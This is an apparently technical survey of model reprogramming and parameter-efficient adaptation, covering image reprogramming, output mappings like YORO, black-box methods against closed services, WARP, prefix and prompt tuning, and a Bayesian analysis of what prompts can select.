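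For programs that add learned numbers to the input, log R grows at most in proportion to the program's size, up to a logarithmic factor. A bigger frame may therefore separate the classes better but need more examples. Ye and colleagues proved this bound for linear models and for ReLU networks of fixed depth, but not for transformers. They also constructed a family of two-class tasks on which the number of examples needed grows with both R and H, whatever the learning method.

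The main experiment used six small networks trained on upright handwritten digits. The new task was to tell whether a digit turned by 90 degrees was odd or even, but the networks output only a digit label. The input transformation either left the image unchanged or applied one of four rotations. The output mapping was either a single threshold, such as "5 and above is odd", or any of the 1,024 ways to label the ten digits odd or even. The table gives error rates in percent with 3,200 training images, for fully connected networks and for LeNet, a small convolutional network.

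| Input transformation | Output mapping | Fully connected | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Threshold | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| None | Any relabelling | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| Four rotations | Threshold | 36.1 | 33.5 |
| Four rotations | Any relabelling | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Improving only one side helped by four to eight points. Improving both removed nearly all the errors, and 50 training images were enough to do this. More data couldn't make up for a poor choice on either side. Untrained networks with the most flexible options had error rates of 44% and 51%, close to guessing. Englert and Lazić's random networks classified digits well, which is consistent with this result because their programs had thousands of adjustable pixels, while the programs here had a choice of four rotations.

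The formula's bound is far too loose to predict the 50 images. With four rotations, 1,024 relabellings and 3,200 examples, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the extra error is below 58 percentage points, which is worse than guessing. Lowering the bound to five points would take more than 400,000 examples. The theory helps explain what makes reprogramming harder to learn, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide how many scans to collect.

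A second experiment, on artificial data, is weaker evidence. Ye and colleagues compared giving the same flexibility to the input transformation or to the output mapping. They built both versions to contain exactly the same predictors, so the errors had to be identical, and they were in every case. The more useful half of the experiment compared two systems that had equal error rates for different reasons, one because it merged source labels and the other because it restricted the output mapping. With all eight pairs of inputs affected, each system lost 40 points of accuracy. Estimates from samples attributed 39.2 of those points to information loss in the first system and 40.0 to the restriction in the second.

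### How much the learned input contributes

One of the four input transformations in the digit experiment was ideal. In practice, training has to find a program by adjusting many thousands of pixel values, and it may contribute less than the whole system's accuracy suggests. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by leaving the program untrained and improving the output mapping. Its method, YORO, passes each training image through the frozen model once and records all 1,000 scores, not just the top label.

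YORO then applies linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s. For each new class c, it calculates the average list of scores, μ_c, and the share of training images in that class, π_c. It also calculates a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the scores vary together among images of the same class. A new image with scores z goes to the class with the highest value of

z·Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

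This amounts to a linear layer that needs no gradient descent. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to scores that separate the classes reliably. Suppose two classes differ by an average of one point in both their "tench" and "goldfish" scores. If the two scores vary independently within each class, with a variance of 4 for tench and 0.25 for goldfish, the goldfish score gets sixteen times the weight.

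With few examples, the estimate of Σ is unreliable, so YORO blends it with a simpler matrix that treats all the scores as independent and equally variable. It chooses the mix by testing six proportions on held-out images. An optional extension, YORO-FP, then trains the program for up to 20 passes through the data and keeps the trained program only if accuracy on the held-out images improves.

Li and colleagues compared YORO with published results for earlier mappings, all obtained by training a program for 200 passes. The figures below are average accuracies on twelve image datasets. In the two frame columns, the program surrounds the image, which keeps its original size. In the last column, the image fills the input and the program lies on top of it. ResNeXt-101 is a much larger image classifier than ResNet-18.

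| Output mapping | Passes spent training the program | ResNet-18, frame | ResNeXt-101, frame | ResNet-18, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 27.2 | – | – |
| Frequency | 200 | 37.2 | 47.6 | – |
| Iterative | 200 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| Bayesian | 200 | 45.3 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| BLM+ | 200 | 46.7 | 53.8 | 50.7 |
| Learned linear layer | 200 | 56.3 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| YORO | 0 | 54.7 | 67.4 | 69.1 |
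| YORO-FP | Up to 20 | 57.0 | 71.4 | 71.9 |

Changing the output mapping while training the program the same way raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 27% to 56%. YORO did better than every counting rule without training a program. In its overlay version, the program starts and stays at zero, so the classifier receives an ordinary enlarged photograph and all the adaptation happens in the output mapping.

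The paper's main comparison favors YORO more than the table does. With a frame, YORO reaches 68.6% for ResNet-18 and 78.2% for ResNeXt-101, about 22 and 24 points above BLM+. But Li and colleagues resized every image to 192×192 for YORO, while the earlier methods had used the original sizes. At its original 32×32 pixels, a CIFAR-10 photograph covers only 2% of the input. With equal image sizes, as in the table, the lead over BLM+ falls to 8.0 and 13.6 points, so much of the apparent benefit of the new mapping came from using larger images. At equal sizes, a trained program with a learned linear layer also beats YORO on both networks.

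YORO also outperforms earlier methods on CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. Li and colleagues gave CLIP 20 fixed descriptions of each class and treated the matching scores as the outputs. With 16 training images per class, YORO averaged 77.2% accuracy across eleven datasets and four versions of CLIP, compared with 71.4% for the strongest earlier method tested. Training the program afterwards gave 77.0%. On a set of flower photographs, YORO took 17 seconds to train and reached 94.0%, while the closest competitor took 6,562 seconds and reached 91.8%. Without blending the covariance matrix, YORO's average accuracy fell to 72.7%.

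The input still matters for some tasks, most clearly for reading house numbers. On SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street photographs, ResNet-18 with YORO got 60.6% right in the overlay version. Li and colleagues raised accuracy to 83.4% by holding the output mapping fixed and training only the program. Updating the mapping as well added only 1.3 points more. With original-size images in a frame, YORO-FP raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy on the same digits from 52.4% to 81.2%. On traffic signs, accuracy in the overlay version rose from 75.9% to 84.5%, though a learned linear layer with 200 passes of program training reached 89.5%.

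These exceptions fit the theory. A classifier trained on photographs of animals and objects already gives different scores to different breeds of dog or kinds of flower, so a good output mapping only has to use those scores. Its training does less to separate a 3 from an 8, but a learned input program can increase that separation. The classic demonstrations of reprogramming used squares and handwritten digits, the kind of task where the program helps most. For tasks closer to ordinary photographs, much of what earlier papers credited to reprogramming may have been available from the frozen scores without it.

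### The price of a closed service

YORO works without gradients, but it needs the service to return its full list of scores. BAR and BlackVIP also need probabilities, and they must query the service many times. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on ten image datasets, with 16 training images per class and a version of CLIP as the closed service. Unadapted CLIP averaged 57.2% accuracy. BAR raised this to 61.4% using 613 million queries for training and testing, and BlackVIP raised it to 62.9% using 754 million. Ordinary gradient descent on the same model reached 74.4%.

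The gap was wider when the service was a conventional image classifier and all the training data were available. BAR averaged 20.4% and BlackVIP at most 34.8%, compared with 56.8% with true gradients. This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that BAR nearly matches reprogramming with full access. The medical tasks may have been easier for BAR, since they involved little data and few diagnoses, while one of the ten datasets here has 397 classes. Zhang and colleagues were also testing their own competing method, although they used the official code and recommended settings for the others.

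The AReS method sends each training image to the service once. It trains a linear layer on top of a freely available network to reproduce the service's probabilities, then trains a program on this local copy with true gradients. AReS doesn't query the service again, even to classify new images. It averaged 65.4% on the ten datasets with CLIP as the service, using about 20,000 queries.

Zhang and colleagues also tried LLaVA, GPT-4o and Clarifai on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images showing ten kinds of land use. LLaVA, an open model, and GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, both take images and text. Clarifai is a commercial image classification service. The costs include both training and testing.

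| Method | LLaVA accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o cost | Clarifai accuracy | Clarifai cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.1% | 59.4% | $14.60 | – | – |
| BAR | 34.1% | 59.1% | $72.20 | 68.1% | $48.10 |
| BlackVIP | 39.4% | 60.1% | $101.00 | 72.1% | $67.30 |
| AReS | 73.1% | 87.2% | $0.30 | 83.2% | $0.20 |

They suggest that powerful models such as GPT-4o are less sensitive to the small changes on which query methods rely. A simpler possible explanation is that BAR made too few queries to GPT-4o. Testing cost $14.60 for 8,100 images, so BAR's training bill of $57.60 paid for about 32,000 queries, compared with about a million for LLaVA, and a noisy gradient estimate may need far more than 32,000. On LLaVA, BAR and BlackVIP failed even with the larger budgets, but a program trained with true gradients reached 91.3%, so a program could change LLaVA's answers a great deal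 and the query methods didn't find it. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on GPT-4o, because it requires access to the model's gradients.

AReS avoids the problem by not reprogramming the service, and the service contributes only modestly to its success. On EuroSAT, AReS reached 85.7% with CLIP as the service. The local network reached 80.1% without any queries, using a program and a linear layer trained only on the labelled images. A company that wants to classify satellite images may therefore get most of the benefit from a free network on its own computer.

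On some tasks, all of these methods did worse than unadapted CLIP. On photographs of food, unadapted CLIP got 85.9% right, AReS got 68.8%, and even a program trained with true gradients got only 81.6%. On car models, AReS fell 22 points below unadapted CLIP. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is an inherent limit of changing the input, and they offer a variant of AReS that goes back to the unadapted service when the local copy looks too weak.

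For conventional classifiers, though, the output mapping is part of the problem. With true gradients and Bayesian label mapping, their reprogrammed classifier got only 6.2% of the cars right. Li and colleagues reported a similar baseline of 5.4% for ResNet-18 with a frame and the same mapping. YORO raised that to 22.5% by using all 1,000 scores, without changing the image size or training the program.

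## Soft prompts and prefixes learned for language models

Gradient descent can change the pixels of an image program by any small amount, but text consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "who" and "where". Researchers therefore first learned rules that replace tokens with other tokens. From 2021, several groups instead learned vectors, which gradient descent can adjust as it does pixels, and placed them among the embeddings.

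### Reprogramming text classifiers

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, repurposed a question classifier to predict where a surname comes from. The classifier was trained to sort questions into six types, including questions about people, places and numbers. A learned program replaces the characters of a surname with words from the classifier's vocabulary, and a fixed mapping converts the classifier's label into an origin, so "location" means Scottish and "entity" means Korean. The program turned "Murphy" into a string of words that included "world", "city" and "university", and the classifier labelled this string "location" even though it makes no sense as a question.

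Each replacement depends on five characters, the one in that position and two on either side. A table θ holds a score for every combination of character, relative position and word, and the program adds up five of them:

score(word) = θ₋₂(tᵢ₋₂, word) + θ₋₁(tᵢ₋₁, word) + θ₀(tᵢ, word) + θ₁(tᵢ₊₁, word) + θ₂(tᵢ₊₂, word)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then draws a word according to these probabilities. With 66 characters and 1,205 words, the table contains 397,650 adjustable numbers.

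Drawing a word is a discrete choice, so it has no gradient. When Neekhara and colleagues had access to the classifier's weights, they trained the program on blends of words and gradually sharpened each blend until it was close to a single word. When they could see only the predicted label, they used reinforcement learning. The program received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and training made the word choices that led to correct answers more likely.

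The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the fifteen combinations. An LSTM network processes text one token at a time, a Bi-LSTM does so in both directions, and a CNN is a convolutional network.

| Network | Original task | New task | With weights | With labels only | Untrained network, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Surnames | Questions | 95.2 | 68.6 | 28.2 |
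| Bi-LSTM | Surnames | Questions | 97.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| CNN | Questions | Surnames | 99.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| Bi-LSTM | Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 86.8 | 83.3 | 84.0 |

A program with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers might do most of the classifying itself. To check this, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer network on the same windows of five tokens. It got 84% of the questions, 72% of the surnames and 75% of the tweets right. Reprogramming with access to the weights did better in every combination, so the frozen network contributed something. But its training may not always have mattered. On the Arabic tweets, the trained Bi-LSTM beat the untrained one by 2.75 points, or 11 of the 400 test tweets.

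### From token swaps to learned vectors

Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) applied adversarial reprogramming to ordinary language tasks. They kept the attack's name in *WARP*, which stands for "word-level adversarial reprogramming", and credited the 2018 image experiments as their inspiration. Their frozen model was RoBERTa, which has 355 million weights and was trained to fill in hidden words.

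To classify a film review, WARP adds a marker for a hidden word after the review and puts learned vectors around the text. It also learns one vector V for each class. If f is the model's output vector at the hidden word, the probability of class c is

p(c) = exp(V_c · f) / Σ exp(V_k · f)

where the sum runs over all the classes k. The embeddings of the review itself stay as they are, just as the program for counting squares left the squares untouched. In terms of the formula O ∘ f ∘ I, the vectors around the text belong to I and the class vectors to O. With 20 vectors around the text, three classes and 1,024 numbers per vector, WARP trains 23,552 numbers.

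On GLUE, a set of nine language understanding tasks, WARP scored 81.6 and the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa 88.1. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also varied the number of learned input vectors and measured the average on validation data:

| Method | Numbers trained per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| WARP, class vectors only | Up to 3,072 | 72.4 |
| WARP, 1 input vector | Up to 4,096 | 78.8 |
| WARP, 8 input vectors | Under 11,000 | 82.1 |
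| WARP, 20 input vectors | Under 25,000 | 84.8 |
| Adapters | 3 million | 88.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 355 million | 88.9 |

Here the learned input added 12 points to the score achieved with a learned output mapping alone, whereas for many image tasks a good output mapping made the learned program almost unnecessary. The gain varied widely between tasks. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the score rose from 32.8 without input vectors to 60.6 with twenty. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it rose from 70.9 to 88.2. On RTE, a similar task with far fewer training examples, it rose by only 3.6 points.

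The claim that WARP outperformed GPT-3 with only 32 training examples is weaker. On one of the two tasks, WARP got 82.4% right and GPT-3 75.6%. On the other, WARP got 69.1% and GPT-3 69.0%, and GPT-3 was ahead on the validation data. Each WARP result also came from a vote among 20 separately trained versions.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found reprogramming easier to understand for text than for images. It isn't obvious why putting a bitmap around a digit should make a fish classifier recognize digits, but language is "a shared space for both program and data", since a person can write both a text and an instruction about it in the same language.

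### A prefix in every layer

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, reached a similar method by starting instead from written prompts. Putting "Barack" before a gap makes a language model much more likely to continue with "Obama". They wanted a context that would have the same kind of effect on a whole task, such as summarising an article. In early trials, GPT-2 and BART failed to follow written instructions like "summarize the following table in one sentence", and only GPT-3 succeeded.

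In every layer, a language model's attention mechanism computes a key and a value for each position. The key determines how strongly other positions attend to that position, and the value is the information they receive from it. Prefix tuning adds a few positions at the front and learns their keys and values directly in every layer, instead of computing them from tokens. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and its keys and values have 1,024 entries each, so a prefix of ten positions contains 10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520 numbers, or 0.14% as many as the model has weights. BART has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, and each gets its own prefix.

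The loss is the usual one for language models, but it counts only the tokens of the desired output y:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | prefix, input, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Training the prefix directly was unstable and sensitive to the starting values. Li and Liang instead trained a smaller matrix and a feed-forward network that computed the prefix from it. After training, they kept only the prefix. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, later argued that computing the prefix this way is a key factor in matching full fine-tuning. It gives the prefix's keys and values a shared structure, and they showed that estimating those keys and values then takes fewer training examples.

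A prefix's starting values matter most when data are scarce. Random values gave poor and erratic results. Li and Liang got better results by starting from the activations the model produced for real words. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated words, such as "elephant", but even unrelated words worked better than random values. Longer prefixes helped up to about 10 positions for describing tables and 200 for summarising. Beyond that, they lowered the training loss but gave slightly worse test results, a sign of overfitting.

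In one task, GPT-2 Medium had to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. It scored 69.7 with a prefix and 68.2 after full fine-tuning on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes scored 2.9 points higher on average. Fine-tuning was better when BART summarized news articles. It scored 37.3 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, compared with 36.1 for a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model and 35.1 for one with 0.1%.

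Prefixes also did better than fine-tuning on topics that were missing from the training data. On one dataset of tables, GPT-2 Medium scored 45.6 BLEU on new topics with a prefix and 27.7 after fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller for GPT-2 Large, which scored 47.7 with a prefix and 43.1 after fine-tuning, so the medium model's large gap partly reflects how badly fine-tuning worked on it. Li and Liang suggested that leaving the weights unchanged preserves general abilities, but they called the reason for the prefixes' advantage an open question.

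Li and Liang also tested soft prompts, in which training changes only the embeddings of the added positions and the frozen model computes everything above them. On the restaurant task, soft prompts scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty, well below the full prefix. Li and Liang concluded that soft prompts are less expressive than prefixes, and that hard prompts are less expressive still, because each vector in a hard prompt must be the embedding of a real token.

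Ten embeddings contain only 10,240 numbers, so the soft prompt had far fewer trainable parameters than the prefix. But doubling the number of parameters didn't help, which suggests that the location of the change mattered too. Li and Liang also treat the soft prompt's score as an upper bound for hard prompts. That holds for hard prompts of the same length, and only if gradient descent found the best vectors.

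### Soft prompts and the size of the model

Only months later, the soft prompt succeeded as a method on its own. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) described their method as a simplification of prefix tuning, though they had developed it at the same time as Li and Liang's method and WARP. They learned vectors only at the input and needed no learned output layer, because the model wrote the class name as text.

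They froze five sizes of T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, the largest with 11 billion weights. They put the soft prompt before the embedded input and trained it with the usual loss on the correct answer. By default, they used 100 vectors and 30,000 training steps. They initialized the vectors with the embeddings of the class names, then used embeddings of common words for the remaining vectors.

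Lester and colleagues tested the method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight hard language understanding tasks. Prompt tuning scored below full fine-tuning on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and had closed at 11 billion weights, even compared with a version fine-tuned on all the tasks together. At that size, prompt tuning scored 90.5 on average, and a majority vote among five prompts for each task raised the score to 91.3. Prompt tuning also beat written prompts. T5-Large with a soft prompt outscored GPT-3, a model over 220 times larger that was given worked examples in its input.

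Li and Liang, by contrast, had found that learned embeddings were not enough. Model size is one likely reason for the difference. GPT-2 Medium, which they used, has 345 million weights, while *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods that train few parameters, reports that prompt tuning matches fine-tuning at about 10 billion. The tasks also differed, since most SuperGLUE tasks require choosing among a few labels, while describing a restaurant requires writing a full sentence.

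The architecture may also matter. In GPT-2, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so a soft prompt at the front is processed the same way whatever text follows. T5's encoder passes information in both directions, so from the second layer on, the activations at the prompt's positions can depend on the input text.

The other choices also mattered less as models grew. Most T5 models needed more than one learned vector, though going beyond 20 brought only small gains, while the largest model gave strong results with just one. On the small models, starting the vectors from random values worked clearly worse than starting them from class names, but on the largest model both worked equally well.

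T5's original training strongly affected how well learned prompts worked. The model had been trained to fill in passages missing from texts, and every correct output began with a special marker. Lester and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could easily stop the model from producing these markers, but that doing so with a prompt would be hard. Three of the five unmodified models scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced a valid class name. Often they copied part of the input or returned nothing.

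To avoid this, Lester and colleagues trained T5 on ordinary text continuation for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original number, before freezing the weights. Their main results come from these modified models. The largest model did well even without the extra training. For the middle sizes, the extra training changed a behaviour that gradient descent apparently could not find an input to change.

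Lester and colleagues also compared prompt tuning and fine-tuning on unfamiliar kinds of text, training the model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and testing it on six other question sets. The soft prompt had a large advantage on only one set, drawn from school textbooks, where it scored 66.8 and the fine-tuned model 54.3. On the other five, its score differed from the fine-tuned model's by −1.8 to +1.2 points, with an average of −0.1. They also trained on pairs of duplicate questions and tested on paraphrases from the news. The soft prompt was ahead by 3.2 points, but the two methods were about equal when they swapped the training and test data.

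### What a prefix does in one attention head

The effect of a prefix on a single attention head can be worked out exactly. A head is one of several units in each layer that move information between positions. Suppose a position has the query q, a vector computed from its activations. The head compares q with the key kⱼ of every available token j and gives the token the score

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values vⱼ:

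o = Σ exp(sⱼ)·vⱼ / Z, where Z = Σ exp(sⱼ)

A prefix adds further keys and values. Call the prefix values u₁, u₂ and so on, their scores t₁, t₂ and so on, and the sum of exp(tₗ) over the prefix P. The new output is

o′ = [Σ exp(sⱼ)·vⱼ + Σ exp(tₗ)·uₗ] / (Z + P)

The first sum equals Z·o, by the definition of o. If α = P / (Z + P) is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, the output becomes

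o′ = (1 − α)·o + Σ βₗ·uₗ, where βₗ = exp(tₗ) / (Z + P)

The new output is therefore the old output scaled down, plus a weighted sum of the prefix values, with weights βₗ that add up to α. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) uses the same rearrangement to describe prefix tuning as a second attention process running in parallel with the original, and derives a similar form for soft prompts.

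The prefix has to compete with the input for attention. Take a prefix of one position with a score of 2 and an input of n tokens that all score 0. Then P = exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and Z = n, and the prefix gets a share of 7.39 / (n + 7.39). That is 0.42 for 10 tokens but only 0.007 for 1,000. Training could raise the prefix's score to make up for this, but then it would crowd out short inputs:

| Input tokens | Share of a prefix scoring 2 | Share of a prefix scoring 6.6 |
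|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.42 |

Real inputs are less uniform. If a head concentrates on a few high-scoring tokens, a thousand irrelevant ones add little to Z and hardly dilute the prefix. Still, the calculation fits Li and Liang's finding that prefixes matched fine-tuning on tables but not on news articles, which were 17 times longer. They listed several possible reasons, including the articles' length, the larger training set and the greater difficulty of summarising.

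### Eliciting skills or teaching them

The formula for o′ also shows that a prefix can't change the relative weights a head gives to the input tokens. If a head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2, a prefix that takes half the attention reduces them to 0.4 and 0.1. A still has four times the weight of B, because both weights have the same new denominator. If the head copies information from A and a new task requires copying it from B, no prefix can make the head switch. The prefix values are the same for every input, so they can't cancel A's contribution or supply B's. LoRA can make the head switch, because changing the matrices that produce queries and keys changes the attention scores.

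*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) states that prompts, soft prompts and prefixes can't change the relative attention over the content and can only bias an attention layer's output. On this account, a prefix can elicit and combine skills that the model already has, but it can't teach the model a task that needs a new pattern of attention.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefixes to find out what information GPT-2 encodes. On the trained model, the prefixes did as well as or better than small classifiers attached to its activations. On a GPT-2 with random weights, they did worst of all and barely beat always giving the most common answer. So the prefixes depended heavily on what GPT-2 had already learned, as soft prompts did on T5. Untrained networks aren't always useless, though, since random image networks could read digits with a suitable program.

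The proof covers a single layer and assumes that the queries and keys of the input tokens stay the same when a prefix is added. In the second layer they change, because they are computed from the first layer's output, which the prefix has altered. Suppose the second layer originally gives A and B scores of 1.4 and 0, which again means weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In the first layer, the prefix received a share of 0.1 at A's position and 0.6 at B's, because the two positions have different queries. If the prefix value raises a token's second-layer score by 5 times that share, the scores become 1.9 and 3.0. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.75, so B now has three times as much weight as A.

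Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, made this objection and looked for the effect in two open chat models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. They trained prefixes for each model and examined the attention weights in the last layer. After they left out the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining weights, they found that the relative attention among the input tokens had changed considerably.

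This direct evidence is limited to heatmaps for two example texts. Wang and colleagues also measured how similar Qwen's eighteenth-layer activations were before and after training, where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scaling. LoRA left the similarity at 0.998. A prefix of 16 positions reduced it to 0.880, one of 32 to 0.824 and one of 64 to 0.796. These figures show that a prefix disturbs a deep model far more than LoRA does, but they don't measure attention.

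The objection refutes the claim that prefixes can't change relative attention anywhere in the model, but it doesn't show that they can produce whatever attention pattern a new task requires. A prefix influences attention in later layers only through how the frozen weights transform its values, while LoRA can change the scores in any layer directly. On the broader question of what prompting can do, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) reaches a much more favourable conclusion, while *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) identifies limits that only a change of weights can overcome.

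### Comparisons with LoRA

Wang and colleagues were puzzled that engineers had largely abandoned prefix tuning in favour of LoRA. Language models had become larger and more capable since 2021, which should have given prefixes more skills to elicit. Their experiments included three classification tasks: recognising 28 emotions in online comments, sorting encyclopaedia abstracts into 14 categories, and answering questions about dates with six possible answers. Each training set had one example per class. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

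| Model and task | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, emotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, abstracts | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, dates | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, emotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, abstracts | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dates | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

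Prefix tuning came last in every row, on average 21 points behind LoRA. On LLaMA2-7B, its scores were close to chance on two of the three tasks. This seems to reverse the 2021 results, in which prefixes did especially well with little data and soft prompts caught up with fine-tuning as models grew, but the experiments are hard to compare. Li and Liang's smallest training sets had 50 examples, while these had between 6 and 28. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on full datasets and matched fine-tuning at 11 billion weights, more than either model here has.

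The training settings may also have hurt the prefix's performance. Wang and colleagues report using a constant learning rate (the step size in gradient descent) of 0.00002. Li and Liang had warned that prefixes are very sensitive to the learning rate, and Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for soft prompts but 0.001 for fine-tuning. A near-chance result from a capable chat model might mean that training went wrong, not that no good prefix exists.

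Wang and colleagues blame the competition for attention that appears in the formula for o′. A long prefix drowns out a short input, and a long input drowns out the prefix. The second problem gets worse as models work through longer texts, including their own written reasoning. Their alternative, PrefixMemory-Tuning, takes the prefix out of the softmax. In place of a scaled-down output plus prefix values, the head produces

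o′ = o + φ(q)·M

M is a learned matrix, and φ is a simple fixed function applied to each entry of the query. The original output is not scaled down, and the weight of the added term no longer depends on the input's length.

On average, this version beat LoRA by 8 points and prefix tuning by 29. But the improvement doesn't prove the diagnosis, because the method also replaces the prefix with M, which can add a wider variety of vectors. For LLaMA2-7B, M contains 16.9 million numbers over all heads and layers, about twice as many as a prefix of 32 positions. An experiment that changed only the softmax and kept the ordinary prefix would separate the two explanations.

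PrefixMemory-Tuning also did better than LoRA when trained on more data. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model on 50,000 critiques of worked solutions. On Minerva-Math, a set of quantitative problems, the model solved 62.5% with their method and 23.9% with LoRA. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the scores were 23.3% and 16.7%, a difference of two problems. These results are weak evidence about prefixes in the original sense, because the learned matrix computes a new vector from each query and adds it to a hidden activation, which is much closer to an adapter than to extra input.

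A company choosing between the methods has more than accuracy to consider. LoRA with rank 8 on LLaMA2-7B trains 4.19 million parameters, ten times as many as a soft prompt of 100 vectors. A LoRA update merged into the weights doesn't slow the model down, but the merged model then serves only one task. A soft prompt takes up positions in every input, which adds some computation, but one copy of the model can process requests from many customers in one batch, each with a different prompt. Li and Liang suggested giving every user a prefix trained only on that user's data, which the operator could delete without changing anything else.

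Trained prefixes are also useful for long documents. While a language model processes a text, the software caches the keys and values of every token in every layer. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, at two bytes per number, the cache takes up about half a megabyte per token. A document of 100,000 tokens would need about 52 gigabytes, nearly four times the size of the model's weights. Cartridges, a method introduced in 2025, trains a much shorter cache for a document in advance and loads it whenever someone asks about that document.

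Such a cache is a prefix in Li and Liang's sense, but it has to store the contents of a text rather than how to perform a task. The argument about relative attention doesn't rule this out, because the prefix values can add new information to a head's output even though, within a single layer, the prefix can't change the head's relative attention to the input tokens.

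## A coin-flip predictor and the limits of what a prompt can select

The attention argument applies to one layer at a time and holds only partly for deeper networks. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead studied how a network's training data affects what a prompt can do. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, a task simple enough that one can calculate the best possible predictions exactly, and then tried to redirect the networks with prompts.

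### From random coins to Bayes' rule

In each round of training, the software clears the network's memory, picks a coin with a random probability of heads (its bias) between 0 and 1, flips the coin 100 times, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that sequence. The network never receives the bias as an input, so it has to predict each flip from the earlier ones.

Among training sequences that begin with heads, the average loss on the second flip is lowest when the predicted probability of heads equals the share whose second flip is also heads. That share is more than one half because coins biased toward heads produce more of these sequences. Averaged over all biases, the first flip is heads half the time and the first two flips are both heads a third of the time, so the share is (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

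The same reasoning works for longer sequences. The best prediction is the average bias of the coins, with each coin weighted by its probability given the flips so far. These probabilities form the posterior distribution, and a predictor that averages in this way is Bayesian. After n flips with h heads, the posterior probability of a coin with bias θ is proportional to

θʰ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ

and the average bias is

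P(next flip is heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. It has a lower average loss over the training sequences than any other predictor, so gradient descent pushes a flexible enough network towards it even though nobody writes it into the code. The trained networks' activations fit this account, since their two main directions of variation tracked the number of flips and the ratio of heads to tails, the only quantities needed to apply the rule.

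### A prompt as evidence about the coin

To prompt this predictor for a coin with a bias of 0.2, one can put made-up flips before the real ones. The rule counts both kinds alike. Eight flips with one head give (1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.2, which is the right prediction. But if the next ten real flips include four heads, the prediction rises to (5 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 0.3. A 0.2 coin lands heads at least four times in ten about 12% of the time, so this will happen fairly often. A longer prefix is harder to shift:

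| Prefix | Prediction after the prefix | After 10 more flips with 4 heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 8 flips, 1 head | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 98 flips, 19 heads | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 998 flips, 199 heads | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The posterior's variance is at most 1/(4n) whatever the flips are, so a long enough prefix always narrows it to almost a single coin bias. The table assumes the network follows the rule exactly, but a network trained only on sequences of 100 flips may well no longer follow it after 998 flips.

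The strongest evidence for a task can look quite unlike the task. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied a predictor whose training coins all had a bias of either 0.2 or 0.7. The obvious prompt for the 0.7 coin is ten flips with seven heads. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then makes the 0.7 coin about 340 times as likely as the other:

(0.7/0.2)⁷ × (0.3/0.8)³ ≈ 340

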